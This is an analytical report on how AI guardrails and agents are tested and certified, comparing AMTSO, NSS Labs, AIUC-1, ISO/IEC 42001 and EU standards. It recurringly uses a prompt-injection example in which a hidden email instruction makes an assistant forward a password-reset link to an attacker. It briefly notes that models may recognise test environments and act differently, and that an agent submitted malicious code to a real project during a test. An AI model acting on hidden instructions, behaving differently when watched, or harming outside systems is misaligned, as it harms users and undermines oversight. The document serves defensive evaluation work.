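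Because the assistant may behave differently each time, the tester repeats the attack and reports how often each outcome occurred, with a margin of error. AMTSO also recommends a final run without the guardrail. If the link no longer arrives, something else changed during the test, and the guardrail may not be what stopped the earlier attacks.

The tester puts each run into one of six classes:

| Outcome | Example in the email assistant | Credit to the guardrail |
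|---|---|---|
| Prevented | The guardrail removes the hidden line, blocks the outgoing email or makes the user confirm it | Prevention |
| Detected but not prevented | The guardrail raises an alert, but the link still reaches the attacker | Detection only |
| Model refusal | The model declines the instruction without any action by the guardrail | None |
| Model recognition | The model remarks that the email looks suspicious, but forwards the link anyway | None |
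| Missed | The link reaches the attacker and the guardrail does nothing | None |
| Inconclusive | The mail server crashes, or the logs contradict one another | Undecided |

The second class should have its own count because a late alert can still help. An administrator who sees it within a minute may be able to cancel the reset link before the attacker uses it. If the attacker has stolen a customer list instead, the alert comes too late to get it back.

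### Why a model refusal earns no credit

AMTSO has testers report the model's refusals but give the product no credit for them unless it demonstrably caused them. Otherwise, a guardrail that did nothing could look effective. A guardrail might cause a refusal by inserting a warning above a stranger's email that leads the model to ignore an instruction hidden in it.

This rule works well for a guardrail that checks outgoing email, because such a guardrail acts only after the model has followed the instruction. It works less well for one that scans incoming email, because if the scanner removes the message before the model reads it, nobody can tell whether the model would have refused the instruction anyway.

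Suppose that without a guardrail the attack succeeds in 40 out of 100 runs. Product A scans incoming email and stops 90% of the attacks, whether or not the model would have followed them. Product B checks outgoing email and stops 95% of the stolen links that the assistant tries to send.

| | Prevented by the product | Model refusals | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 0 | 60 | 40 |
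| Product A, scanning incoming email | 90 | 6 | 4 |
| Product B, checking outgoing email | 38 | 60 | 2 |

Product A has more than twice as many preventions, but the user is safer with product B. About 54 of A's 90 preventions were of attacks that the model would have ignored. Ranking the products by preventions would break AMTSO's rule that the same protection should earn the same score.

A fairer measure is the share of the 40 successful attacks that each product prevents. Product A prevents 36 (90%) and product B prevents 38 (95%). A tester who does enough of AMTSO's runs without the guardrail can get the figure of 40 from them, but the draft gives no formula for using it.

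### Who supplied the attacks, and who saw the result?

Vendors collect attacks, so they are a useful source of test cases. But a vendor's product is likely to do well on attacks its own staff found. Suppose a test contains 200 attacks, of which 120 came from one vendor. That vendor's product stops all 120 and 56 of the other 80, so it scores 88%. A rival that stops 80% of each group scores eight points lower overall, even though it stops more of the 80 attacks that came from elsewhere (64 compared with 56).

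AMTSO advises testers not to give any single vendor's attacks disproportionate weight, but it doesn't set a maximum share. It also advises them to disclose whether their attacks came from vendors, published research or their own staff, and to report how many came from each where feasible. If testers publish the results for each source separately, readers can make the comparison above themselves.

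AMTSO also prefers evidence that the tester can observe to assurances from the vendor. A guardrail's dashboard might show "threat blocked" even though the reset link reached the attacker's inbox. The tester can check their own mail server to see whether the link arrived.

The draft also accepts the product's own logs as observable evidence, although the vendor's software writes them. The logs are most useful for showing whether the guardrail or the model stopped an attack. Some products report only daily totals, which don't show what happened in an individual run. AMTSO tells testers to state that limitation and rely on what they can observe from outside the product.

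### Why false positives need their own figure

Most of a guardrail's alerts can be false even when its error rates look low. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an attack, and a guardrail detects 99% of attacks but also flags 1% of legitimate emails. For every 10,000 emails, it raises on average about one correct alert and 100 false ones, so only about 1% of its alerts are correct.

An office that receives 2,000 emails a day would get one real attack every five days, along with about 100 false alarms. Staff who have dismissed those may well dismiss the real alert too.

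Better detection hardly changes this. Even if the guardrail caught every attack, about 99% of its alerts would still be false. A lower false-positive rate makes much more difference:

| False-positive rate | False alarms per 10,000 emails | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 50% |

To demonstrate the rate in the last row, a laboratory would have to test 30,000 legitimate emails without a false alarm. As before, the demonstrated rate is 3 divided by the number of clean runs.

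The usual mix of test cases hides the problem, because attacks are far more common in a test than in a real mailbox. If a laboratory used 500 attacks and 500 legitimate emails, the guardrail with the 1% false-positive rate would raise 495 correct alerts and 5 false ones, so 99% of its alerts would be correct.

Combining attacks and legitimate cases in one score can be even more misleading. The testing company SecureIQLab, for example, has designed a test of AI firewalls with 24 attack scenarios and 8 false-positive scenarios. If a tester counted correct results across a set like that, a product that blocked everything would score 75%.

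AMTSO wants testers to report false positives separately and, where useful, break them down by type of work and by how badly they affect the user. The legitimate cases used to test for false positives should look risky. AMTSO's examples include an authorised bulk export of records to an approved internal destination, and a developer asking an agent to search for exposed passwords.

A guardrail can also look better than it is by asking users for approval. AMTSO counts a request for user confirmation as prevention, so a guardrail that asked about every outgoing email could get a perfect prevention score, even though real users may approve the requests without reading them. AMTSO asks testers to distinguish these requests from automatic blocks and to describe whether each request gives a reasonable user enough information to decide.

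### Keeping the test away from real systems

An agent that follows a malicious instruction during a test can harm people who have nothing to do with the test. AMTSO tells testers to use only synthetic or approved data and to avoid real credentials and live user accounts. Testers should host any website or server that the attack needs themselves, or isolate it from the public. Without such isolation, an agent can affect real systems, as Mythos 5 did in July 2026 when it submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test.

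Isolation makes the test safer but more artificial, and a model may recognise an artificial mailbox. The run without the guardrail gives some protection against this. If the model identifies the mailbox as a likely test and ignores the hidden instruction, the link doesn't arrive, so the tester drops the attack instead of crediting the guardrail. The remaining attacks work even when the model identifies a likely test, so the test may miss others that would work in a real office.

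AMTSO's draft guideline asks testers to imitate the real environment as closely as they can and to report which parts they simulated. A test of an office assistant, for instance, should include realistic documents, permissions and daily tasks. The draft does not discuss models that change their behavior in response to signs of a test.

### Does the guideline avoid the older schemes' failures?

The guideline is advice to testers, not a certification scheme. It has no pass mark, so a vendor can't do only the minimum needed to pass. Readers of a test report should instead get separate results for each kind of attack, the false positives and the known limits of the test, which is far more informative than a place on an approved list.

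The lack of fixed rules also makes results harder to compare. AMTSO leaves the number of repetitions to the tester, so one laboratory could run each attack once and another fifty times, and both could say they had followed the guideline. The laboratory that ran each attack once would have to justify that choice, but only in its own report.

Buyers may also misread AMTSO's name as a seal of approval. AMTSO has a separate, general standard for how testers conduct tests, including how they announce them in advance. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) opens by stating that the test complies with that standard. This statement concerns the tester's conduct, not the quality of any product. The methodology also excludes standalone firewalls for AI agents, so a buyer looking for one would learn little from the test.

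The rules about where attacks come from should make it harder to tailor a product to the test. But the draft doesn't require testers to use default settings or obtain the product as an ordinary customer would. A vendor could submit a special configuration, as Qihoo did, and readers would learn of it only if they compared the configuration in the report with their own. The draft doesn't call for adaptive testing either. AMTSO is considering whether to publish a standard set of attacks, which would make results easier to compare but would let vendors train their classifiers on those attacks.

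AMTSO's draft has no rule about who chooses or pays the tester. The SecureIQLab plan follows a template for AMTSO's general standard and contains a section on funding, so readers of some tests may find out who paid. Disclosure would let readers take into account a laboratory's incentive to please its customer, though it wouldn't remove that incentive.

Six of the guideline's 14 named contributors worked for security vendors (three of them for Gen Digital), seven worked for testing companies, and one was an individual member. Some of AMTSO's rules still make vendors' products look worse, because they give no credit for model refusals and prevent false positives from being hidden. This is the opposite of what Anderson's complaint about protection profiles would lead us to expect from rules that vendors helped to write.

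The guideline deals with outdated results mainly by making them easier to recognise. Reports should name the product and model versions, and AMTSO warns that results may not transfer to another model or release. But the guideline sets no expiry date or retesting interval, so a vendor could keep advertising a result after replacing the classifier that produced it.

### The NSS Labs framework

NSS Labs, a revived company that tests security products, released its own framework for guardrails on 28 April 2026. Unlike AMTSO's guideline, which is written for any tester, the framework is a plan for the company's own laboratory. It covers eight areas, including prompt injection, evasion techniques, the agent's use of tools and the guardrail's effect on performance.

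NSS Labs and AMTSO differ mainly in how much vendors know before the test. NSS Labs doesn't let vendors see the test cases in full, so that they can't tune their products to the test. AMTSO has no such rule. However, a vendor that thinks a result is wrong needs to see the attack. AMTSO advises testers to keep the prompts, logs and tool records long enough for vendors to review them and dispute the results. A laboratory could therefore hide its attacks until the test is over and then show each vendor the ones its product missed.

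NSS Labs may also be stricter about settings. In June it tested a cloud security service, which is a different kind of product from a guardrail. NSS Labs' *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* (2026) states that the test used the recommended or default configuration, and it reports false positives separately, with 15 of 4,098 legitimate samples wrongly blocked. Testing guardrails this way would leave less room for a special configuration.

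NSS Labs says the guardrail framework includes hundreds of thousands of attack variations. That count overstates the framework's coverage if many of the variations are rewordings of the same few scenarios, because a guardrail that stops one rewording may stop the rest.

NSS Labs and AMTSO both fit the test to what the vendor claims, which is a weakness. NSS Labs tests the features each vendor has publicly documented and says it doesn't aim to name a single winner. AMTSO advises against penalising a product for missing attacks hidden in images if the product doesn't claim to inspect images.

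This is fair to specialised products, but it brings back the problem exact conformance was meant to solve in Common Criteria. A guardrail advertised only as a text scanner could score 98% on text attacks, while a rival that also checks tool calls scores 94% on a harder set. A buyer who saw only the percentages would choose the text scanner, which leaves the email assistant's outgoing mail unguarded. Testers could prevent this by listing every untested kind of attack beside the score, and AMTSO asks for a description of what the test left out.

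### What results are there so far?

Neither framework appears to have produced public results for guardrails yet. In July, AMTSO (2026) said that members were running initial trials. NSS Labs' *Why Enterprises Need a Better Way to Evaluate AI Security* says that testing has begun and that reports will follow once it finishes later in 2026. It is too early to know whether either method can distinguish good guardrails from bad ones.

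In March, before either framework came out, F5 published the results of a test of its AI Guardrails product. It had engaged SecureIQLab to attack the product with 19,679 test cases. F5 reports that the product was between 95.7% and 99.7% effective in five of the ten attack categories tested, and gives no figures for the other five. F5 says it had no involvement in designing or running the test, but it did choose the laboratory. Its summary also gives no false-positive rate, so a buyer can't tell how much legitimate work the product would block to achieve those results.

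In the same month, NSS Labs published a white paper for buyers, with contributors from F5, AWS and Microsoft. F5 hosts a copy titled *Evaluating enterprise AI security*. The paper advises buyers to expect vendors to disclose their test methods, the limits of their coverage and their "false-positive tradeoffs". F5's copy includes advertisements for the SecureIQLab result between sections.

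## Who certifies AI agents, and on what authority?

AMTSO's guideline describes how to examine a guardrail, but it doesn't lead to a certificate. Companies can have their AI agents certified under AIUC-1, a private standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also arranges insurance for agents. *AIUC-1 Explained*, published by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, described it in mid-2026 as the only published standard for agents with both independent certification and built-in adversarial testing. AIUC-1 is voluntary and no government backs it, so its authority depends on how AIUC runs it and whether buyers trust the results.

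AIUC announced itself in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Fortune (2025) reported that it planned to build the insurance, audits and certification that businesses would want before relying on agents. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the company had raised $40 million. Its first insurance customer was ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents. The policy covers data leaks and financial losses caused by an agent's false statements, according to *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (TBPN Digest, 2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist.

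Security executives from large companies advise AIUC on the standard. Many of them buy agents, which should make them stricter than the vendors who shaped Common Criteria profiles. But sellers also helped shape the standard. Mindgard lists ElevenLabs among the companies that contributed technical advice, and ElevenLabs was the first to earn the certificate.

### What AIUC-1 requires

In July 2026 AIUC answered a consultation by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* includes the text of the standard's 15 July release, which has 51 requirements in six groups. Only six of them call for testing by outside experts:

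| Group | Requirements | Example | Requirements for outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data away from other customers | 0 |
| Security | 10 | Detect prompt injection and other hostile input | 1 |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful answers | 3 |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls | 2 |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of what the agent does | 0 |
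| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks | 0 |

An auditor checks the rest by examining evidence. According to Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against the standard, the auditor has to review the agent's production code, configuration and logs as well as policies. But most of the accountability group consists of plans, policies and records. A vendor can also meet either of the two society requirements by documenting guardrails instead of building them, since AIUC's wording is "implement or document".

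AIUC uses the example of an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund to show how evidence and testing fit together. The vendor first shows the settings that restrict the agent to approved tools, the limits on its payments, and the records of its tool calls. An outside tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority or reach restricted data. This sensibly combines conformance testing with adversarial testing. However, human approval for sensitive actions is only a supplementary control, which the vendor may leave out.

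The email assistant described earlier would face similar checks. Its vendor would have to limit the data the assistant can reach, protect credentials such as the password-reset link, watch for prompt injection, and block actions beyond the assistant's authority. At least every three months, an outside tester would try to make the assistant misuse its tools.

AIUC-1 covers the whole agent, so testers don't need to separate the guardrail's effect from the model's. That suits a customer who buys the finished assistant and cares only whether an attack succeeds, but it is less useful to a company that wants to use the same guardrail with another model. The 51 requirements don't include repeating the attacks with the guardrail off, as AMTSO recommends, or measuring how much legitimate work the guardrail blocks.

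The requirements also set no maximum for the share of attacks that may succeed. In AIUC's refund example, the test report records the acceptance criteria, and the customer decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Customers therefore need the report as well as the certificate. Another requirement could make such details harder to get, because vendors must control how much technical information they release, and AIUC's examples of what to limit include system configurations and performance metrics. Withholding this information makes attacks harder, but customers need it to understand what a pass means.

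### From scoping to certificate

Schellman, an accounting and audit firm, was the first that AIUC authorised to audit against the standard. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes a process that takes most organisations four to eight weeks:

1. The vendor settles which agent the assessment will cover.
2. AIUC compares the vendor's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard and identifies gaps.
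3. AIUC works with the vendor to close the gaps.
4. AIUC attacks the agent, testing for prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and other failures.
5. The auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms to the standard.

AIUC then reviews the material and issues a certificate valid for 12 months. During that time, AIUC tests the agent at least once a quarter, and the auditor returns after a year.

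The first step leaves the vendor a lot of freedom. Zeltser, a security executive who has long written about compliance certificates, objects in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so vendors decide what counts as one and which agent to submit. A vendor with five agents could certify only the safest and advertise the certificate on the page where it sells all five. Zeltser advises buyers to find out exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

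AIUC seems to understand the problem. It offered the FSB separate definitions of an agent and an "agentic system", which includes the model, prompts, memory, tools, permissions and human oversight. A buyer would learn much more from a certificate that listed all of these than from a product name.

The quarterly tests are a clear improvement on the older schemes, but the vendor still controls testing between them. AIUC told the FSB that a change to the model, prompts, tools or permissions should lead to a fresh assessment of whatever it affects. But under AIUC-1, the vendor decides which changes need formal approval and runs its own tests on those changes before releasing them.

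It is also unclear what happens when an agent fails a quarterly test. Mindgard found no published repair procedure or grace period. A buyer who sees a valid certificate in month eleven can't tell from it whether the agent passed its latest test, so Zeltser recommends asking for that result.

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. Mindgard reports that the January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added many for voice agents, which had become common. By contrast, FIPS 140 took seven years to complete a change of version. Because AIUC's revisions are so frequent, two agents certified six months apart may have met different requirements, so buyers also need to know which revision applied.

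### How many attacks are in the test?

Published figures for the size of the test vary. Schellman (2026), announcing its role, mentioned "thousands" of adversarial scenarios, and Sensiba refers to thousands of prompts. Mindgard gives more than 5,000 scenarios, but explains that this includes many versions of the same attack, such as one hidden instruction in several languages. AIUC's requirements don't set a number. The 5,000 figure is therefore best understood as the size of a library that testers draw from, not as a count of different techniques or a minimum for every certificate.

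This difference affects how much a clean result would prove. If an agent resisted 5,000 independent attacks, its true failure rate would be below about 0.06%, with 95% confidence. But if the library held 50 basic attacks in 100 versions each, and the versions of each attack tended to succeed or fail together, the bound would rise to 5.8%, as with the repeated scenarios discussed earlier.

An agent that answers telephone calls has different weak points from one that writes code, so even a very large attack library can include few attacks that suit a particular agent's tools.

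### Who accredits the auditors?

AIUC accredits the auditors itself. A firm starts with provisional accreditation and becomes fully accredited after a witness audit, in which AIUC observes the firm at work. Sensiba was provisionally accredited during its witness audit and announced its full accreditation on 4 November 2026 (Sensiba, 2026). It named five other firms in the programme, including Schellman, BDO and Grant Thornton. Another of the five, Coalfire, had announced provisional accreditation in May (Coalfire, 2026).

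ANAB, an American board that accredits certification bodies, accredited Schellman for ISO/IEC 42001, according to Schellman's own announcement. That is a different standard from AIUC-1, but some accounts suggest that an outside body accredits AIUC-1 auditors. AI Era's *AIUC-1*, for example, calls Schellman the "first ANAB-accredited AIUC-1 auditor".

BSI, the British standards body (unrelated to the German agency with the same initials), also audits companies' controls for AIUC-1. Its page advertising this service, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, lists accreditations from three national bodies. All three are for ISO/IEC 42001, but a reader could easily assume they cover AIUC-1.

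### One company in four roles

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and earns money from the insurance that certified companies can buy. According to Zeltser, security researcher Zack Korman argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. If AIUC sets a strict standard or runs a tough test, it could lose a customer for its certificate and then for its insurance.

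The vendor also chooses its auditor, so auditing firms compete for repeat business and face the same pressure to be lenient as Common Criteria laboratories. Zeltser points to SOC 2, a widely used report in which an accountant examines a service company's general security controls. Promises of "fast and easy" reports have threatened its credibility.

AIUC also helps vendors prepare for its own tests. According to Schellman, AIUC finds the gaps, works with the vendor to fix them and then tests the result. This probably makes agents safer, but it gives AIUC a reason to pass them, because failing an agent would mean admitting that its own advice hadn't worked. The American rules for cryptographic laboratories forbid staff from testing a module that they helped to design or document. Schellman says that it acts only as an assessor and never as a consultant, but the attacks are run by AIUC, which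 does advise the vendor.

Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit ratings. Companies pay the agencies that rate their debt, and this contributed to the inflated ratings that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is awkward for AIUC because, according to TBPN Digest's summary, it modelled its standard partly on the ratings of Moody's, one of those agencies.

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives the company a reason to certify agents carefully. A rating agency loses nothing directly when a bond it rated highly defaults, but if AIUC certifies a dangerous agent and the agent causes an insured loss, AIUC suffers too.

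The strength of this argument depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard, citing unnamed media reports, says AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs the policies, sets the prices and signs up customers on behalf of insurers such as Beazley, which pay the claims. AIUC keeps a commission on each premium and may earn an extra one if claims stay low.

An example with invented figures shows how much of a loss might reach AIUC. Suppose 100 vendors each pay it $50,000 a year for testing and certification, and 20 of them also buy insurance, at $100,000 each:

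| | Amount |
|---|---|
| AIUC's income from certification | $5,000,000 |
| Premiums that customers pay | $2,000,000 |
| AIUC's ordinary commission, at 15% | $300,000 |
| AIUC's extra commission if claims stay low, at 5% | $100,000 |

Suppose an insured agent leaks a customer database and the insurer pays a $10 million claim. AIUC then loses its extra commission of $100,000, which is 2% of what it earns from certification. If the leak came from one of the 80 uninsured agents, AIUC would lose no commission.

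AIUC could still suffer in the longer term. An insurer that lost $10 million on $2 million of premiums might end the partnership, and AIUC would then struggle to sell either product. So the founders are right that they have more to lose than a rating agency does. But serious losses may be rare, so a lenient certifier could profit for several years before the first one.

The insurer, Beazley, has a much stronger reason than AIUC to want honest tests. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance because it would put insurers' own capital behind their assessments of risk. If Beazley's experts examine AIUC's tests closely and can demand changes, the insurance may well keep certification honest. If they mostly rely on the certificate, nobody with much money at stake is checking the tests.

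AIUC disclosed to the FSB that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance. It also said that certificates should never replace a customer's own judgement and that assessors' conflicts of interest should be transparent, and it warned that relying on a few assurance providers could cause "correlated false confidence". This is good advice, and buyers should apply it to AIUC as well.

### Certificates for the company instead of the agent

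ISO/IEC 42001 has the outside supervision that AIUC-1 lacks. This international standard, published in late 2023, covers an organisation's "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which it governs its use of AI. National bodies accredit the companies that issue the certificates. BSI, for example, holds accreditations from American, British and Dutch bodies (BSI, 2026). A separate standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, includes rules on impartiality, conflicts of interest and the competence of auditors, according to a summary by iTeh Standards.

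However, a company can earn this certificate without anyone attacking its agents. Sensiba, which sells audits for both standards, notes that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work. A company could hold the certificate while its email assistant forwarded password-reset links to strangers, as long as it had proper procedures for finding and handling the fault. Those procedures are valuable, but a buyer can't learn from the certificate how often the assistant fails.

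The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry association, runs STAR, a public registry where providers show which security and privacy controls they have. Its extension, STAR for AI, draws on CSA's catalogue of controls for AI. A buyer can learn from a registry entry that a provider filters its agent's inputs, but STAR, like ISO/IEC 42001 certification, sets no minimum for how many attacks the filter must stop.

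In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) began letting companies with an AIUC-1 certificate display a "trustmark" beside their entry. The mark makes certified companies easier to find, but it reduces the result to yes or no, which is how checkbox compliance began in the older schemes. It isn't quite an independent endorsement, because the Alliance helped develop AIUC-1.

In October, AIUC gained a more established partner, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which governs SOC 2. Together they offer what they call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The offering combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). A month later, BlackLine, which sells software to finance departments, announced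 that it had earned AIUC-1 certification (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

The AICPA's name will probably help AIUC-1 win acceptance among accountants and their clients. But a partner that shares in a product does not provide the same oversight as an outside body that can withdraw a certifier's accreditation.

ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 therefore have opposite weaknesses. A buyer could ask for both, as Zeltser suggests, and learn from the first that the company is well organised and from the second that someone has tested the agent by attacking it. But the supervision of ISO/IEC 42001 certification wouldn't make the AIUC-1 tests any more independent.

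### NIST, the WDTA and the European Union

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage industry-led standards and open protocols for agents, and to support research on their security and identity. The initiative does not certify agents, and it is not binding. NIST's general framework for managing AI risk is also guidance and does not lead directly to a certificate. NIST's older work already influences private tests. AIUC, for example, suggests that vendors base their list of possible attacks on NIST's published classification.

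Mindgard considers NIST the most likely to produce a rival to AIUC-1, and expects that a NIST-backed standard would be very influential with federal agencies. FIPS 140 gained its force from purchasing rules, and a NIST standard for agents could gain force the same way, without a new AI law.

The World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA), a non-governmental organisation in Geneva, has gone further towards a test method. Its 2025 standard, AI-STR-04, covers security tests of a single running agent, including its model, memory and tools. A running agent is the right thing to test, because the email assistant's failure appears only when it reads a message and acts on it. Developers and outside laboratories can use the method, but the WDTA has no power to require it. The standard's focus on single agents also makes it poorly suited to attacks that spread from one agent to another.

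Only the European work has legal force. The EU's AI Act requires companies that make "high-risk" AI systems to protect them against attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. An email assistant that screened job applications would count as high-risk, though an ordinary one normally would not.

The draft standard prEN 18282 sets out cybersecurity specifications for AI systems to support this part of the Act. Companies won't have to use it, but once the European Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to have met the duties the standard covers. The exact wording therefore matters a great deal, and vendors have a reason to do only what it requires. Most makers of high-risk systems will also assess themselves, without an outside laboratory.

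The European standards bodies missed their original April 2025 deadline for these standards, and that November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. An AIUC-1 certificate can't replace the standards in the meantime, because it doesn't by itself demonstrate compliance with the Act.

### The schemes and the four failures

The table compares the schemes on the four failures of the older certificates. It leaves out NIST's initiative, which has no certificate to compare.

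| Scheme | Checkbox compliance | Products built for the test | Evaluators whom the vendor chooses and pays | Certificates that lag behind products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Partly avoided: testers attack the agent, but there is no numerical pass mark and much of the rest is documents | Partly avoided: the attack library grows each quarter, but AIUC helps vendors prepare | Not avoided: the vendor picks the auditor, and AIUC tests, certifies and earns from insurance | Largely avoided: tests at least quarterly, though with no published rule for a failed retest |
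| ISO/IEC 42001 | Not avoided: a company can pass without any test of its agent | Doesn't arise, because there is no agent test | Partly avoided: the vendor picks the certifier, but national bodies supervise it | Not addressed: the certificate covers procedures, not product versions |
| STAR for AI | Not avoided: entries list controls, not how well they work | Doesn't arise, because there is no agent test | Depends on the certificates a provider lists | Depends on how often the provider updates its entry |
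| AMTSO guideline | Largely avoided: no pass mark, and separate results for each kind of attack | Partly avoided: testers disclose where attacks came from, but needn't adapt them | Not addressed: no rule on who chooses or pays the tester | Partly avoided: reports name versions but have no expiry date |
| WDTA AI-STR-04 | Partly avoided: it covers the running agent | At risk, because vendors can rehearse a published method | Depends on who commissions the test | Depends on how often someone repeats the test |
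| prEN 18282 (draft) | At risk, because meeting the wording will bring a legal benefit | Depends on the final text | Not avoided: most companies will assess themselves | Partly avoided: the Act requires a new assessment after a substantial change |

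## How could a guardrail certificate avoid these failures?

Computer security became a serious problem in the 1960s, when people began to share machines and defence agencies had to keep ordinary users away from classified data. Many experts thought the solution was to set security standards and test systems against them. Sixty years later, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Baker calls that approach "at best a partial success", but still the closest anyone has come to a solution.

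Choi, who teaches law and computer science, is more pessimistic. In *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, Choi describes how NIST tried to standardise programming languages. In 1972 it adopted COBOL as the first federal standard language. Compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, handled COBOL differently from vendor to vendor, so NIST began testing them for conformance. The testing worked, and within a few years more than 60% of the government's domestic computer sites used COBOL.

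NIST then fell behind. It issued standards for FORTRAN and BASIC in 1980, but didn't issue one for C until 1991, long after programmers had adopted the language. Agencies ignored the rules or waived them informally, and increasingly bought commercial software instead of writing their own. NIST also tried to standardise software development in general, but found no consensus on good practice. When Choi counted, six of the nine NIST federal computing standards still in force concerned cryptography. Choi concludes that such standards work best for narrow tasks, and that an agency can't codify expert consensus where there is none.

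A review from the research institute RAND is more hopeful. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven American security regimes, in fields such as nuclear power, health records and card payments, to learn how governments might get AI companies to protect their models. They found that regimes with capable leadership, clear requirements, independent checks and real penalties can change how much companies invest in security, but they had too little data to say which regime produces the best security. An article from Lawfare, a law and security publication, likewise credits sector-by-sector rules with substantial improvements but criticizes "checklist compliance", especially in the rules for cloud services and the electricity grid.

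These views conflict less than they seem to. Choi's evidence counts most heavily against certifying an agent as "secure", because nobody agrees on what that would mean, and much less against a narrow claim, such as that a guardrail stops email to unknown addresses. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* draws on case studies from eight fields and reports that experts in all of them found early design choices hard to undo, so the designers of guardrail certificates should decide carefully now.

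### Public tests and hidden ones

A published test suite lets vendors prepare and other laboratories repeat the results, but vendors can also tune a classifier to it. A scheme could publish a core of exact tests, keep its attack scenarios hidden, and regularly replace some of those scenarios. NIST's algorithm server works somewhat like this, because vendors know the method but not the inputs. A scheme can also announce its method without revealing the cases. According to AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), the laboratory published its plan on 23 March and began testing on 4 April.

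Suppose a scheme has 600 hidden scenarios and replaces 200 of them every quarter. It can use the 400 that remain to compare one quarter with the next. If a guardrail stops 98% of the old attacks but only 85% of the new ones, the vendor may have fitted it to the old ones, or the new ones may be harder. To find out which, the scheme can run both sets against a guardrail whose vendor has seen neither.

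Hidden scenarios are hard for outsiders to check, and a faulty one could fail a good product. *EnvOS* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers, proposes checking each finished scenario before use, because a sound template can still generate a faulty scenario. Testers run a script that behaves correctly, which must pass, and scripts with deliberate defects, which must fail. For the email assistant described earlier, one script would forward the password-reset link to the attacker and another would send an ordinary reply to a customer. If the scoring program doesn't fail the first and pass the second, the laboratory should discard the scenario. A program that passes this check may still score other responses incorrectly.

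Secrecy and reproducibility still conflict, but the scheme can publish the scenarios once it retires them. Before testing, it could publish a hash of the whole hidden set. After the scenarios are released, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody altered the set after seeing the results. Until then, a second laboratory could confidentially rerun a sample of the tests.

Guardrails that run on the vendor's own servers are harder to test, because every hidden email passes through those servers and the vendor can keep a copy. A contract can forbid this, but a certification scheme can't easily check whether the vendor complies. It would be safer to treat a scenario as known to the vendor once the vendor's servers have received it, which means writing many more scenarios.

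### A fixed budget for attackers

Hidden scenarios don't adapt to the guardrail, so a certificate also needs results from human testers who adapt their attacks to it. Patel notes that certification schemes limit the search for unknown flaws by time, public sources and assumed attacker strength, and that real attackers don't have these limits. Patel advises vendors who face strong attackers to buy deeper testing separately.

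A guardrail certificate should include penetration testing, because attackers will adapt. The scheme should set and publish the number of testers, how many days they have, what tools they use and what they know about the product. A buyer learns much more from "Two testers found one way through in ten days" than from "penetration tested".

The same effort can buy either depth or speed. The table shows three ways to spend 60 tester-days a year, if the testers start afresh in each round:

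| Schedule | Hardest weakness a round could find | Longest wait before testers look for a new weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One round of 60 tester-days | One that takes 60 tester-days | 12 months |
| Four rounds of 15 | One that takes 15 | 3 months |
| Twelve rounds of 5 | One that takes 5 | 1 month |

A sensible compromise is one long search a year plus frequent automated tests, with another search after a major change. Testers should also keep their notes so later rounds can build on earlier ones.

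A fixed budget will not set the same standard for long, because attack tools improve. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) projects that AI agents will find vulnerabilities at an accelerating rate while people's capacity to repair them stays roughly flat. The projection is a rough one, not based on measurements, but ten days of testing with next year's tools will probably be tougher than ten days now. Certificates from different years are therefore comparable only if the tests used the same tools or the laboratory repeats the older test.

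### Who assigns and pays the laboratory?

In the Gujarat pollution experiment, auditors reported more honestly after researchers assigned them at random, paid them from a common pool and checked their work. A guardrail scheme could copy all three measures. Each vendor would pay the scheme, which would choose a laboratory at random from those qualified to test that kind of product.

Calling a test "independent" doesn't specify who pays for it. *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026) reports that F5, which sells a guardrail, supported the NSS Labs white paper calling for independent validation of guardrails. That support doesn't make the paper wrong, but a certification scheme's rules should specify who may choose the tester and who may fund it.

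RAND's cases show why companies' claims about themselves need checking. The US Defense Department at first let contractors declare that they met its cybersecurity rules. When auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found missing safeguards, including multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to be eligible for contracts. Health regulators also found widespread non-compliance once they began to audit organisations without waiting for a complaint.

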